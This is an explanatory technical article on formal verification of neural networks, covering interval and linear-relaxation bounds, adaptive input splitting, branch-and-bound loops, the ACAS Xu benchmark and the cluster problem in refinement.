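# Adaptive input splitting and parallel refinement in neural network verification

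## Proving a property by cutting the input region into cells

Neural network verification means proving mathematically how a trained neural network behaves on every input in a stated range. It matters most in applications such as aircraft collision avoidance, robotics and power systems, where one wrong output can do serious damage and good test results cannot rule one out. Programs called verifiers attempt these proofs automatically. Most compute guaranteed limits on the network's output over a whole region of inputs, but over a large region these limits are usually too loose to show whether the network behaves as required. The verifier then cuts the region into smaller pieces and computes limits for each one separately. Some pieces need far more cutting than others, so the better verifiers divide the region unevenly (adaptive input splitting) and work on many pieces at once (parallel refinement).

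### The problem, and why testing cannot settle it

A feedforward neural network computes its output in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and passes the result z through a simple nonlinear function. The most common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which returns max(0, z).

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, state the verification problem as an implication: whenever the input lies in a set X, the output must lie in a set Y. Verifiers that cut up the input region usually take X to be a box, with a separate range lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for each input, and fold the output condition into a single number f(x). The task is then to prove that

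f(x) > 0 for every x in the box.

For an image classifier, f could be the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class, with one f for each rival. The domain is the full box, and the margin is the true minimum of f over the domain. An input in the domain with f(x) ≤ 0 is a counterexample, and a single counterexample refutes the property.

Testing can find counterexamples but cannot show that there are none, because a box holds infinitely many points and a fault can lie between the tested ones. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) make this point in *Reluplex* about a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its earlier certification relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which they judged insufficient once a continuous neural network replaced the original lookup table.

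Even when a strong search finds no counterexample, one may still exist. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built networks with known faults in order to catch bugs in verifiers. They picked an input and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin while resisting attack everywhere else nearby. They then discarded every planted fault that a strong gradient-guided search could still find. This left 206 real counterexamples in 26 networks, all of which the usual attacks missed. Ordinary training may rarely produce faults like these, so the result gives no estimate of how common they are.

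SobolBox, an entrant in the field's annual competition, samples the domain, improves the most promising points by optimisation, and reports that the property holds if the extremes it has found are within the limits. Its own description, in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, calls such verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. The competition awards 10 points for a correct verdict and deducts 150 for an incorrect one.

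### Why exact answers are expensive

A ReLU is active when its input is positive, in which case it passes the value through. Otherwise it is inactive and returns zero. Fixing the state of every ReLU makes the network a linear function, so linear programming can search for a counterexample in polynomial time. But n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰ for a network with 300 ReLUs.

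There is probably no general way around this. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete, which places it among a large family of problems for which nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm. Their argument translates 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables (or their negations) with "or", and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. Write true as 1 and false as 0. For a clause with values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the expression

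1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 if at least one value is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The sum over m clauses therefore reaches m exactly when the assignment satisfies all of them. A fast method for deciding whether the network's output can reach m would be a fast method for 3-SAT.

In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in the original proof by Katz and colleagues. Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction needs a component that forces each input to be 0 or 1, but the original component accepts every value between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also supplied a missing argument for the other half of the claim, that a violating input always has a description short enough to check quickly. The problem remains hard even for networks with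 one hidden layer and a single output.

Their repair also implies that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. Within a small region, only unstable neurons count toward that limit. These are ReLUs whose input can be both negative and positive in the region, and all other ReLUs are linear there. Cutting the domain into smaller boxes tends to reduce the number of unstable neurons in each box.

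### Two ways to bound a network over a box

Practical verifiers compute a bound instead of listing the combinations. A bound is a value guaranteed to lie below (or above) the output everywhere in the box, but it may be loose. The gap between the bound and the true minimum (or maximum) output is the bounding error.

The method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer. The lower end of a weighted sum uses the lower end of each incoming range where the weight is positive and the upper end where the weight is negative; the upper end uses the reverse. ReLU, max(0, z), never decreases as z grows, so the method applies it to both ends of the range. The result always contains the true output range, but it can be much wider because the method ignores how the neurons depend on one another. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural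 Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example. Let x lie in [0, 1] and let two neurons compute 2x and −x. Their sum is x, with range [0, 1], but interval arithmetic adds [0, 2] and [−1, 0] and returns [−1, 2]. The upper end is too high because it adds the first neuron's value at x = 1 to the second's value at x = 0.

Linear relaxation keeps track of the dependence. It encloses each nonlinear operation between two linear functions, so that the final bound is a linear function of the input. For a ReLU whose input z lies in [l, u] there are three cases:

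- If u ≤ 0, the output is always 0, and both lines are 0.
- If l ≥ 0, the output always equals z, and both lines are z.
- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. The upper line is the chord u(z − l)/(u − l), and the lower line is αz for any slope α between 0 and 1.

Only the unstable case introduces error. The tightest convex region around the ReLU's graph is then a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The chord is its top edge, and the slopes α = 0 and α = 1 give the two lower edges. For a neuron whose input lies in [−2, 4], the chord is ⅔(z + 2), which at z = 0 is 4/3 above the true output of 0. If a cut leaves one box where the input lies in [−2, 0] and another where it lies in [0, 4], the triangle becomes a line in both boxes and this neuron no longer introduces error. A cut rarely divides a neuron's range exactly at zero, but a narrower range still gives a thinner triangle.

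To obtain a lower bound on f, the verifier starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces each ReLU's value with the lower line if its coefficient is positive and the upper line if it is negative. It then expands the weighted sums of the layer before and continues until only the inputs remain. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, compare the computation required to that of one backward gradient pass. The procedure needs the range [l, u] of every neuron in advance. Of the methods they describe for finding these ranges, the one that gives the tightest ranges is to run the same procedure with each neuron in turn as the output.

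The result is a linear lower bound, f(x) ≥ a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b, that holds for every x in the box. The right-hand side can be minimised without a solver because each input contributes independently. Its minimum is at xᵢ = lᵢ when aᵢ is positive and at xᵢ = uᵢ when aᵢ is negative. If this minimum is above zero, the property holds throughout the box.

### A worked example

Wang and colleagues introduced their verifier, ReluVal, with an example network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, the distance x to an approaching aircraft and the angle y of its approach, and one output, a steering angle. Two hidden ReLU neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. The input region is x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5], and the property to prove is that the output is at most 20.

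| Method and region | 2x + 3y | x + y | Output | Proves "at most 20"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals, whole domain | [11, 27] | [5, 11] | [0, 22] | No |
| Plain intervals, y in [1, 3] | [11, 21] | [5, 9] | [2, 16] | Yes |
| Plain intervals, y in [3, 5] | [17, 27] | [7, 11] | [6, 20] | Yes |
| Linear tracking, whole domain | [11, 27] | [5, 11] | [6, 16] | Yes |

Over the whole domain, plain interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 22, which does not settle whether the property holds. No input produces 22, because the first neuron reaches 27 only at x = 6 and y = 5, and the second falls to 5 only at x = 4 and y = 1.

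Linear tracking carries the expressions themselves forward. Both hidden values stay positive over the domain, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged, and the output is (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y. Its exact range is [6, 16]. In the standard form, the property is f = 20 − x − 2y ≥ 0. Both coefficients are negative, so f reaches its minimum of 4 at x = 6 and y = 5.

Plain intervals can prove the property once the range of y is halved. The two halves give [2, 16] and [6, 20], which together cover [2, 20], although the same two boxes would not prove "below 20". In this example, the error at the upper end is the width of x plus the width of y, so halving y reduces it from 2 + 4 = 6 on the whole domain to 2 + 2 = 4 on each half. Halving x instead would have left an error of 1 + 4 = 5 and an upper bound of 21, which is too high to prove the property. This is why verifiers have rules for choosing which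 axis to split.

The example favors linear tracking because none of its neurons are unstable. At an unstable neuron, ReluVal replaces the lower expression with 0 and often the upper expression with a constant, which loses the dependence on the inputs at that point. If the neuron's input ranges over [−2, 4], the enclosure can be the whole strip between 0 and 4. The triangle is tighter but also leaves a gap. These gaps add up over many layers, and both methods then need the input region to be cut into cells.

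### The branch-and-bound loop

Branch and bound is a procedure that repeats the kind of cut made in the example. A cell is one piece of the partitioned domain, and the verifier keeps a list of open cells that at first contains only the whole domain.

1. Bound: take one or more cells from the list and compute a lower bound on f over each.
2. Drop: discard every cell whose lower bound is above zero, since the property holds there.
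3. Sample: in each cell that remains, run the network on one or more actual points. If f ≤ 0 at any of them, report the counterexample and stop.
4. Cut: divide each remaining cell in two and put both halves on the list.
5. Repeat until the list is empty or the time runs out.

A cell is settled once the verifier has either proved the property there or found a real counterexample. Each pair of halves covers its parent completely, so when the list is empty, every point of the domain lies in some cell with a proof. If time runs out first, the verdict on the domain is "unknown". The loop makes progress because the bounding error shrinks as cells get narrower. Whether it must always finish is a question of completeness and depends partly on the margin.

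Sampling cannot prove a property, but it can help when a bound fails. The property may be false in the cell, or the bound may just be too loose, and a single counterexample, which takes one evaluation to check, shows that the property is false. ReluVal tries the midpoint of each cell. Li and colleagues describe the usual pipeline for control problems in alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier that came first in the 2026 competition. It first runs a gradient-guided search for counterexamples over the whole domain, then makes one bounding pass without any cuts, and starts the splitting loop only if neither step decides the question. The simplest version of the loop is also still in use. Ladner and colleagues list a new entrant, Agate, that combines interval bound propagation with input cuts and runs a simple attack alongside.

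### Cutting inputs or cutting neurons

The loop above branches by input splitting, which cuts the range of one input to make two smaller boxes. Neuron splitting instead picks an unstable ReLU and treats it as active in one branch and inactive in the other. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) compares the two. Splitting an input with range [−2, 1] gives one problem with range [−2, −0.5] and another with [−0.5, 1], which may make some ReLUs stable as a by-product. Splitting a ReLU with input z and output v gives one problem with z ≤ 0 and v = 0, and another with z > 0 and v = z, so that neuron is linear in both. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, where a few cuts shrink the box in every direction. With hundreds or thousands of inputs, as in image recognition, halving one range has little effect, and neuron splitting usually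 works better. In the 2026 competition, PyRAT split inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger networks, while CORA split both at once.

### The ACAS Xu benchmark

Much of the evidence on input splitting comes from one set of prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. The system originally used a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, which is uncomfortably large for certified avionics hardware, so its developers explored replacing the table with neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes. Katz and colleagues turned the prototype networks into a verification benchmark.

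There are 45 networks. The full system has seven input quantities, but the developers reduced two of them (the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory) to a few fixed values and trained a separate network for each combination. Every network therefore takes the remaining five:

- the distance to the intruder
- the angle to the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
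- the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed

The network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, 300 in all, and about 13,000 parameters. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The recommended action is the one with the lowest score.

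Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties, each constraining the networks' scores over a region of inputs. Two require that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, and both held on all 42 networks tested. Another requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring action when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 networks, for reasons the developers considered acceptable.

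In 2017, Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, needed about four and a half days of computing to prove the first ACAS Xu property on 41 networks, and it timed out on the other four. A year later ReluVal, which used input splitting, was about 200 times faster on average, and within four hours it proved a property that Reluplex had left undecided after five days. ACAS Xu is still in the competition's regular track, with 186 instances and a combined limit of six hours, or just under two minutes each. Few instances need that long. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists times from about 1.4 to 39 seconds for six consecutive instances, all of them properties that hold.

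The benchmark has five inputs, which makes it close to ideal for input splitting. A speed-up on it is weak evidence about image networks with thousands of inputs, but better evidence about other problems with few inputs. Such problems are not rare, as the 2026 regular track also includes neural controllers, stability certificates and image generators with two to six inputs.

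## Why bounds are tight in some parts of the domain and loose in others

"Accuracy" can mean three things in neural network verification. A network is accurate if it usually gives the right answer, a bound is accurate if its bounding error is small, and a partition is accurate enough once every cell is settled. A network that does well on test data may still have cells that are hard to settle. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2018), in *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks*, trained a digit classifier to about 97.5% accuracy. They found that changes to a four-by-four patch of pixels in one corner could make it read a 2 as a 1, and proved that changes of the same strength to a three-by-three patch could not.

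A tight bound can still leave a cell undecided if the margin there is small. An error of 0.5 is small enough to settle a cell whose margin is 1, but even an error of 0.01 is too large when the margin is 0.005. Bounding error and margin both vary across the domain, and together they determine how finely a verifier must split it.

### Where the bounding error comes from

Interval bound propagation gives loose bounds partly because it ignores the dependence between neurons. Later layers widen ranges that are already too wide, so the error builds up with depth. Everett, Habibi and How (2020), in *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning*, compared interval bound propagation with CROWN, a linear relaxation method, on networks with two inputs. With one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the error in the lower bounds was 1.50 for intervals, about 7 times the 0.215 for CROWN. On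 a much deeper network, it was 169 for intervals, almost 190 times the 0.896 for CROWN.

Linear relaxation keeps the dependence but introduces an error at each unstable neuron. For a ReLU whose input ranges over [l, u], with l < 0 < u, the upper line is furthest from the true output at zero, where the gap is

−ul/(u − l).

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) derived this gap for their verifier Neurify, the successor to ReluVal, in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*. They also proved that a cell with no unstable neurons has no bounding error, and noted that in most networks only a small proportion of the neurons are unstable over a given input region.

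The chord's gap depends on where zero falls in the range as well as on the range's width. Among ranges of width 2, the gap is 0.5 for [−1, 1], 0.095 for [−0.1, 1.9] and 0 for [0, 2]. Two cells of the same size can therefore have very different errors, depending on how many neurons switch on or off inside them and how close zero is to the middle of those neurons' ranges. ReluVal's constant upper bound can be off by as much as 1.9 on [−0.1, 1.9], which is 20 times the chord's gap.

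An unstable neuron also matters more if the output depends on it strongly. For a network with one hidden layer, *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* (2021) limits the error of an upper bound by a sum with one term per neuron. The terms depend on the distance between the input that maximises the relaxed network and the input that maximises the real one. If these inputs are far apart, a neuron with output weight c can contribute up to |c|u. If they coincide, it contributes at most c times the gap between the ReLU and the triangle's upper edge when c is positive, and nothing when c is negative, because the triangle's lower edges then follow the ReLU exactly. In deeper networks, errors in early layers also widen the computed ranges in later ones, so a stable neuron may appear unstable.

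Smooth activations such as tanh are curved everywhere except at isolated points, so shrinking the cell never removes their error completely. The size of the error depends on the curvature. If the absolute value of a function's second derivative is at most M, the straight line joining the ends of its graph over a range of width w misses the graph by at most Mw²/8. Li and colleagues use the sine function to show how the relaxation has to change with the shape of the curve. Between 0 and π the graph bends downwards, so the joining line is a valid lower bound and a tangent is a valid upper bound. Between −π and 0 the line is the upper bound and a tangent is the lower bound, and a range that includes both parts needs tangents on both sides. Over a range of width 0.4, the joining line misses the sine curve by about 0.02 around its peak but by only about 0.0005 around zero, where the curve is almost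 straight.

*Closing the Loop* (2026), which deals with neural networks in feedback systems, reports that linear enclosures of whole functions can likewise be excessively loose when the curvature changes over the domain or the domain is large. Splitting the domain and recomputing the relaxation on each piece never makes the enclosure looser and usually makes it tighter. The improvement comes from the recomputation, since splitting alone does not change the relaxation.

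The shape of a cell also affects how tight its bounds are, even when its volume stays the same. In the steering example from the ReluVal paper, the error of plain intervals at the upper end was the width of x plus the width of y. A 1 by 1 cell has an error of 2, while a 4 by ¼ cell, which has the same area, has an error of 4.25. But a cell can be long in the direction of an input that barely affects the output without loosening the bounds much.

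### When a bound is good enough

Let m be the margin in a cell and e the bounding error. The verifier computes the lower bound m − e, which is above zero exactly when

e < m.

A cell with a positive margin m is therefore verified as soon as its bounding error e falls below m. The verifier computes only the difference, m − e, and not either number separately. Running the network at any point in the cell gives an output of at least m, so that output minus the computed bound is an upper limit on e.

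For a classifier, the points where f = 0 form the decision boundary. The network's output is continuous, so margins are small near the boundary and cells there need much finer splitting. Cells far from the boundary can stay large even if their bounds are loose.

Xiang and colleagues showed this on a random network with two inputs, each between −5 and 5, and five hidden layers of 10 neurons. An output counted as unsafe if both components were at least 1. Their verifier stopped splitting a cell once the cell's computed output range no longer touched the unsafe region. It finished with 4,095 cells, which were small where the outputs came close to the unsafe region and large elsewhere. An earlier method with a uniform grid needed about 27 times as many.

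A cut usually reduces the bounding error in both halves and often raises the margin in one. A half that contains the point where f is lowest keeps the parent's margin, while a half without it usually has a larger margin and may be settled without further cuts. Repeated cutting therefore produces ever smaller cells around the low points of f and leaves larger settled cells behind at each step. Wang and colleagues observed this kind of imbalance in ReluVal, where some branches of the search went much deeper than others.

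None of this applies to a cell that contains a counterexample, because its margin is zero or negative. The counterexample tends to be easy to find if f is far below zero over a sizeable area, and hard to find if f is only slightly below zero in a tiny area. If f touches zero at a single point, the verifier may keep splitting forever unless it happens to evaluate that point.

### How fast cutting reduces the error

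Interval analysis provides a guarantee that cutting eventually works. Take a domain whose longest side is w and cut every axis into N equal pieces. Let L be a constant such that interval bound propagation, applied to any box inside the domain, returns a range at most L times as wide as the longest side of the box. The excess width is the width of the computed output range minus the width of the true one. Wang and colleagues use the result that, after the cuts,

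excess width ≤ 2L·w/N.

Each cell's longest side is w/N, so its computed range is at most L·w/N wide. That range contains real outputs of the network, so its lower end is at most L·w/N below one of them, and therefore at most L·w/N below the true minimum over the domain. The upper end can be off by the same amount, which gives the factor of 2. A verifier that only has to prove f > 0 uses only the lower end, so its error is at most L·w/N.

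The constant L depends on the interval method as well as on the network. The earlier example 2x − x has a slope of 1, but the interval method computed a range three times as wide as the input range, so L is 3.

Splitting each of d input axes into N pieces produces a full grid of Nᵈ cells. Doubling N halves the limit on the error but multiplies the number of cells by 2ᵈ. For the five inputs of ACAS Xu, 10 pieces per axis make 100,000 cells and 100 pieces make 10 billion. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) gives this exponential growth as the reason input splitting is intractable for image classifiers.

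The ReluVal paper defines the refined output range as a union over a single index i, which combines the i-th piece of the first input with the i-th piece of every other input. Taken literally, this includes only the N cells along the diagonal of the grid. For f = x − y on the unit square with N = 2, both diagonal cells give [−0.5, 0.5], although the true range is [−1, 1]. A sound formula needs a separate index for each input, so that it covers all Nᵈ cells for d inputs. The mistake appears to be in the notation rather than the verifier, because ReluVal keeps both halves of every cell it splits.

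Brucker and Stell (2024), in *(Extended) Interval Analysis*, give a computer-checked proof that interval splitting converges. The proof assumes a limit like L and a bounding method that never returns a wider range for a smaller box.

Xiang and colleagues express the constant in terms of the network's weights. For a network with n layers, weight matrices W₁ to Wₙ, and an activation function whose slope is at most ξ (1 for ReLU), they show that

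excess width ≤ ξⁿ · ‖W₁‖ · … · ‖Wₙ‖ · w.

The paper does not specify the norm ‖·‖. It measures a box by its longest side, so the natural choice is the largest sum of absolute weights going into any one neuron. The proof drops the true output width, so the right-hand side bounds the width of the whole computed range and is a loose bound on the excess.

In the steering example, the hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, so the first norm is 5. The output subtracts one from the other, so the second norm is 2. The longest side is 4, and the theorem limits the excess width to 5 × 2 × 4 = 40. The computed range was [0, 22] and the true range [6, 16], so the actual excess was 12.

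Some methods use a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the output of the function f can change. In *ReachLipBnB* (2022), a method for analysing systems controlled by neural networks, L guarantees a bounding error of at most ε in any cell whose diameter is at most 2ε/L. A verifier can get such a lower bound by evaluating f at the cell's midpoint and subtracting L times half the diameter.

All these guarantees use one constant for the whole domain, so they describe the worst possible cell. For the steering example, the tightest value of L is 7, and the guarantee calls for seven pieces per axis, or 49 cells, although two cells were enough.

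The rate of improvement also depends on the bounding method. A method has order p if its error in a cell of width w is at most K·wᵖ for some constant K. Interval bound propagation generally has order 1, so halving a cell halves the limit on its error. Linear relaxation of smooth functions can reach order 2, so halving a cell divides the limit by four. In a ReLU network, when a neuron switches in the middle of its input range, the gap in its linear relaxation is a quarter of the range's width, so the error is only first order. Once a cut makes the neuron stable, its error disappears.

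Measurements by Everett and colleagues show how much the order of convergence matters. They allowed each method about 100 bound computations, enough for roughly 50 cells, or about seven per axis with two inputs. On the network with one hidden layer, an existing partitioning method cut the interval error from 1.50 to 0.247, a factor of 6, which is close to the factor of about 7 that order 1 predicts. The same method cut CROWN's error from 0.215 to 0.00134, a factor of 160. Order 2 alone would give a factor of about 50, so much of the remaining improvement probably comes from neurons becoming stable and from cutting the worst cells more often.

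### Illustration: what uneven cutting can save

Suppose the domain is a unit square and the bounding error in each square cell equals the cell's width. The margin is 0.01 on 1% of the area and 1 everywhere else. For simplicity, a cell counts as settled when its error is at most its margin.

The hardest part of the square needs cells of width 0.01, so a uniform grid must use that width everywhere, which takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 cells. An ideal adaptive partition uses cells this small only in the hard region, which has an area of 0.01. Each small cell has an area of 0.0001, so 100 of them cover the region, and a few large cells cover the rest.

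Real verifiers cannot place cells so neatly. If a verifier can only divide a square into four equal quarters, the possible cell widths are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and the first width below 0.01 is 1/128. The table gives the resulting cell counts for two hard regions with the same area but different shapes.

| Partition | Hard region | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, width 0.01 | Any shape | 10,000 |
| Ideal adaptive | Any shape that fits the small cells | About 100 |
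| Uniform, width 1/128 | Any shape | 16,384 |
| Adaptive, by quartering | Square of side 0.1 in a corner | 220 |
| Adaptive, by quartering | Strip of width 0.01 along one edge | 382 |

The strip needs more cells than the square because its border, where small cells have to meet large ones, is longer. These counts exclude the work spent on cells that the verifier bounds unsuccessfully and then splits. The corner square has 73 such cells.

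The example also assumes that cells of the same size have the same error and that the margin jumps from 0.01 to 1. In a real network, the error varies among cells of the same size, and the margin changes gradually, so medium-sized cells surround the hard region. If the margin is m along a line and rises in proportion to the distance from it, the number of cells in an adaptive partition grows roughly as 1/m, compared with about 1/m² for a uniform grid.

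Adaptive cutting does not remove the exponential dependence on the number of inputs. With five inputs instead of two, the uniform grid in the illustration would have 10 billion cells. The ideal adaptive partition would still need 100 million, because the hard 1% of the volume has to be filled with cells of width 0.01 in all five directions.

### The cluster problem

Researchers in global optimisation met the same difficulty before neural network verification existed. Their branch and bound algorithms search for the lowest value of a function over a box by splitting the box into cells and dropping any cell whose lower bound is above the best value found so far. This test works poorly near a minimum, because the function there is barely higher than the minimum. The algorithm is left with many tiny cells around the minimum that it cannot drop. In *The Cluster Problem in Multivariate Global Optimization*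 (1994), Du and Kearfott found that this effect depends mainly on the order of the bounding method.

Their argument compares how fast the function rises with how fast the error shrinks. A smooth function is flat at an interior minimum and then rises with the square of the distance. If λ is the smallest curvature there in any direction, then at a distance of n cells of width w the function is higher than its minimum by at least ½λ(nw)². The bounding error is at most K·wᵖ. The algorithm can therefore drop every cell for which

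K·wᵖ < ½λ(nw)², or equivalently n > √(2K/λ) · w^(p/2 − 1).

With a first-order method (p = 1), the right-hand side grows as the cells get smaller, so the cluster includes more and more of them. With a second-order method (p = 2), the right-hand side doesn't depend on w, so the cluster contains at most a fixed number of cells. With a higher-order method (p > 2), the cluster disappears.

Du and Kearfott tested this on two functions of two variables, a simple quadratic and a function with two equal lowest points. For the second function, the number of boxes left at the end changed as follows when they reduced the final box width:

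| Maximum box width | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 0.00625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order bound | 105 | 149 | 291 | 571 | 1,140 |
| Second-order bound | 35 | 23 | 29 | 29 | 27 |

After the first step, the first-order count roughly doubles each time the width halves, as the formula predicts for two variables. The second-order count hardly changes.

A verifier has an easier task than an optimiser because it only has to compare its bounds with zero, not locate the minimum. If the minimum of f is well above zero, the verifier can prove the property on the surrounding cells while they are still large. Clusters appear when the margin, the minimum's distance above zero, is small. *The cluster problem revisited* (Wechsung, Schaber and Barton, 2013) estimates the size of a cluster from the optimiser's stopping tolerance ε. With d variables, the number of cells grows as (1/ε)^(d/2) for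 first-order bounds and does not depend on ε for second-order bounds. In verification, the margin takes the place of ε. On a smooth function of five inputs, a margin 100 times smaller would therefore require up to 100,000 times as many cells with a first-order method.

The constant K matters as well as the order. Wechsung and colleagues show that a second-order method needs only one cell around the minimum if K is at most λ/8, and at most 1 + 2d cells if K is at most λ/4, where d is the number of variables. Above 9λ/4, their upper limit on the number of cells grows exponentially with d. For five variables, the limit is 1 cell at K = λ/8, 11 at K = λ/4 and 3,584 at K = 4λ. These figures assume that the minimum lies in the middle of a cell. If repeated halving puts it at a corner, 2ᵈ cells touch it regardless of the bound.

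One remedy is a tighter relaxation. *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (2017), a survey of ways to shrink the search region, describes another. The optimiser proves that a box around a known minimum contains no other solution, then removes the box from the search.

The result for smooth functions does not carry over directly to ReLU networks, which consist of linear pieces joined at kinks. Kannan and Barton (2017), in *The cluster problem in constrained global optimization*, point to earlier work by Wechsung showing that a first-order method may be enough when the minimum lies at a kink. The function then rises in proportion to the distance from the minimum, not its square, and so grows as fast as a first-order error. If a ReLU network has a single lowest point in a box, that point is at a kink or on the edge of the box, and the function rises from it linearly.

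This probably helps less in large networks. Their flat pieces can be very small, and the function may look smooth at any larger scale, so cells can cluster before they are small enough to reveal the kink. Networks with smooth activations don't benefit at an interior minimum. Neither do many neural controllers, where the quantity to be proved positive is often smooth and its margin shrinks to zero at the equilibrium.

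## Choosing which cells to refine

A verifier with a list of open cells needs one rule for deciding which cells to leave unsplit and another for choosing which cell to split next. The first largely determines how many cells the finished partition has, and the second determines how much the verifier has achieved if it stops early. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) describes several verifiers as versions of one branch-and-bound loop. It puts the rule for choosing the next cell in a separate function, pick_out, so that the rule can vary while the rest of the loop stays the same.

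### Specification-guided bisection

The simplest way to avoid wasted cuts is to cut a cell in half only if its box of possible outputs touches the unsafe set. Xiang and colleagues' 2018 method, specification-guided bisection, applies this rule in the branch-and-bound loop with interval bounds. If a cell needs cutting but its longest side is already at most a tolerance ε, the verifier stops and returns "uncertain". The method leaves out the loop's sampling step, so it cannot report a counterexample and always returns "uncertain" for an unsafe network.

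On the random two-input network described earlier, the method used 3.7% as many cells as the uniform grid but took 7.3% as long (21.45 seconds against 294.37). The time ratio is higher because of failed attempts: the verifier also bounds every cell that it later splits, so bisection that ends with n cells computes 2n − 1 bounds. The 4,095 cells in this test required 8,189 bounds at about 2.6 milliseconds each, which matches the grid's time per cell.

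A second test used a network that predicts where the end of a two-jointed robot arm will be, given two joint angles between 60 and 120 degrees. The guided method proved that the end stays inside a safe rectangle with 15 cells in 0.27 seconds, while the uniform method used 729 cells. Xiang and colleagues do not report whether a coarser grid would also have worked, so part of the saving may come from the uniform grid being finer than necessary.

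Guidance may have saved little in the digit-recognition test. The proof for a three-by-three patch took 512 bisections, and halving the range of each of the nine pixels once, without guidance, already gives 2⁹ = 512 cells.

### Simulation-guided partitioning

Sometimes there is no property to check yet, and the aim is a tight estimate of the network's possible outputs. Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, used sampled outputs in place of the unsafe set. Their algorithm runs the network on sampled inputs and computes the smallest box containing the outputs. It then bisects a cell unless the cell's computed output box lies inside this sampled box. The final estimate is the union of all the cells' output boxes.

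The estimate stays sound because sampling only decides where to stop cutting. The sampled outputs are real outputs of the network, so the box around them lies inside the box around all true outputs. A cell whose bounds stay inside the sampled box therefore cannot extend the estimate beyond the true output box, however loose those bounds are. Cells that produce the extreme outputs usually never pass this test, since the samples fall slightly short of the true extremes. The algorithm stops cutting these cells when they reach a minimum width.

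The test case was again the robot arm, with 1,000 samples and a minimum width of 0.01:

| Method | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform grid | 16,384 | 4.43 s |
| Simulation-guided | 397 | 0.14 s |

Both methods gave the same output range, which lies inside the safe rectangle, at least 1.8 units from every side. Because of that margin, 15 cells had been enough to prove safety. Computing a tight range takes more computation than getting a yes-or-no answer because the verifier has to reduce the bounding error everywhere along the edge of the range, even where the margin is large.

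The printed algorithm stops at the first cell that is too small to cut and merges all remaining cells without cutting them further. Its result therefore depends on the order in which it takes cells from the list, which the paper does not specify. If it always took the newest cell first, the robot arm run could stop after as few as 14 cuts, leaving most of the domain in large cells, but the actual run evidently went on much longer.

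### Greedy partitioning

Everett and colleagues describe the simulation-guided method as taking the newest cell first. They replace this rule with a greedy one that always splits the cell whose output range extends furthest outside the sampled range. The newest-first rule may repeatedly split a cell whose output range extends outside the sampled range but lies well inside the current overall estimate, so tightening it doesn't improve the estimate. The greedy rule splits the cells that are pushing the estimate outwards.

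The algorithm can also adapt to the kind of estimate required. If only lower bounds matter, it measures only how far a cell extends below the samples. For the convex hull of the outputs (the smallest convex shape that contains them), it measures the distance from the hull of the samples instead.

The adaptive greedy version first finds the sampled input whose output is closest to the middle of the sampled range. It then grows a box around that input in steps, for as long as the box's computed outputs stay inside the sampled range. This box needs no splitting, so the algorithm divides the rest of the domain into up to four rectangles and applies the greedy rule to them. Everett and colleagues developed this method for two inputs and left higher dimensions to future work.

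Both greedy versions ran for two seconds to estimate the convex hull of the outputs of a random network with two inputs, 50 hidden ReLUs and two outputs. The greedy rule finished with 280 cells and the adaptive one with 275. Both had an error of 0.018, measured as the extra area of the estimate divided by the true area, so growing a large cell first made almost no difference here. The plain rule's error was more than four times as large with the same CROWN bounds, and about 20 times as large with its original interval bounds. Better selection and better bounds therefore each reduced the error by a factor of four or five.

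The results for the robot arm were similar. Replacing only the selection rule reduced the error by 80%, and replacing the bounding method as well increased the reduction to 96%.

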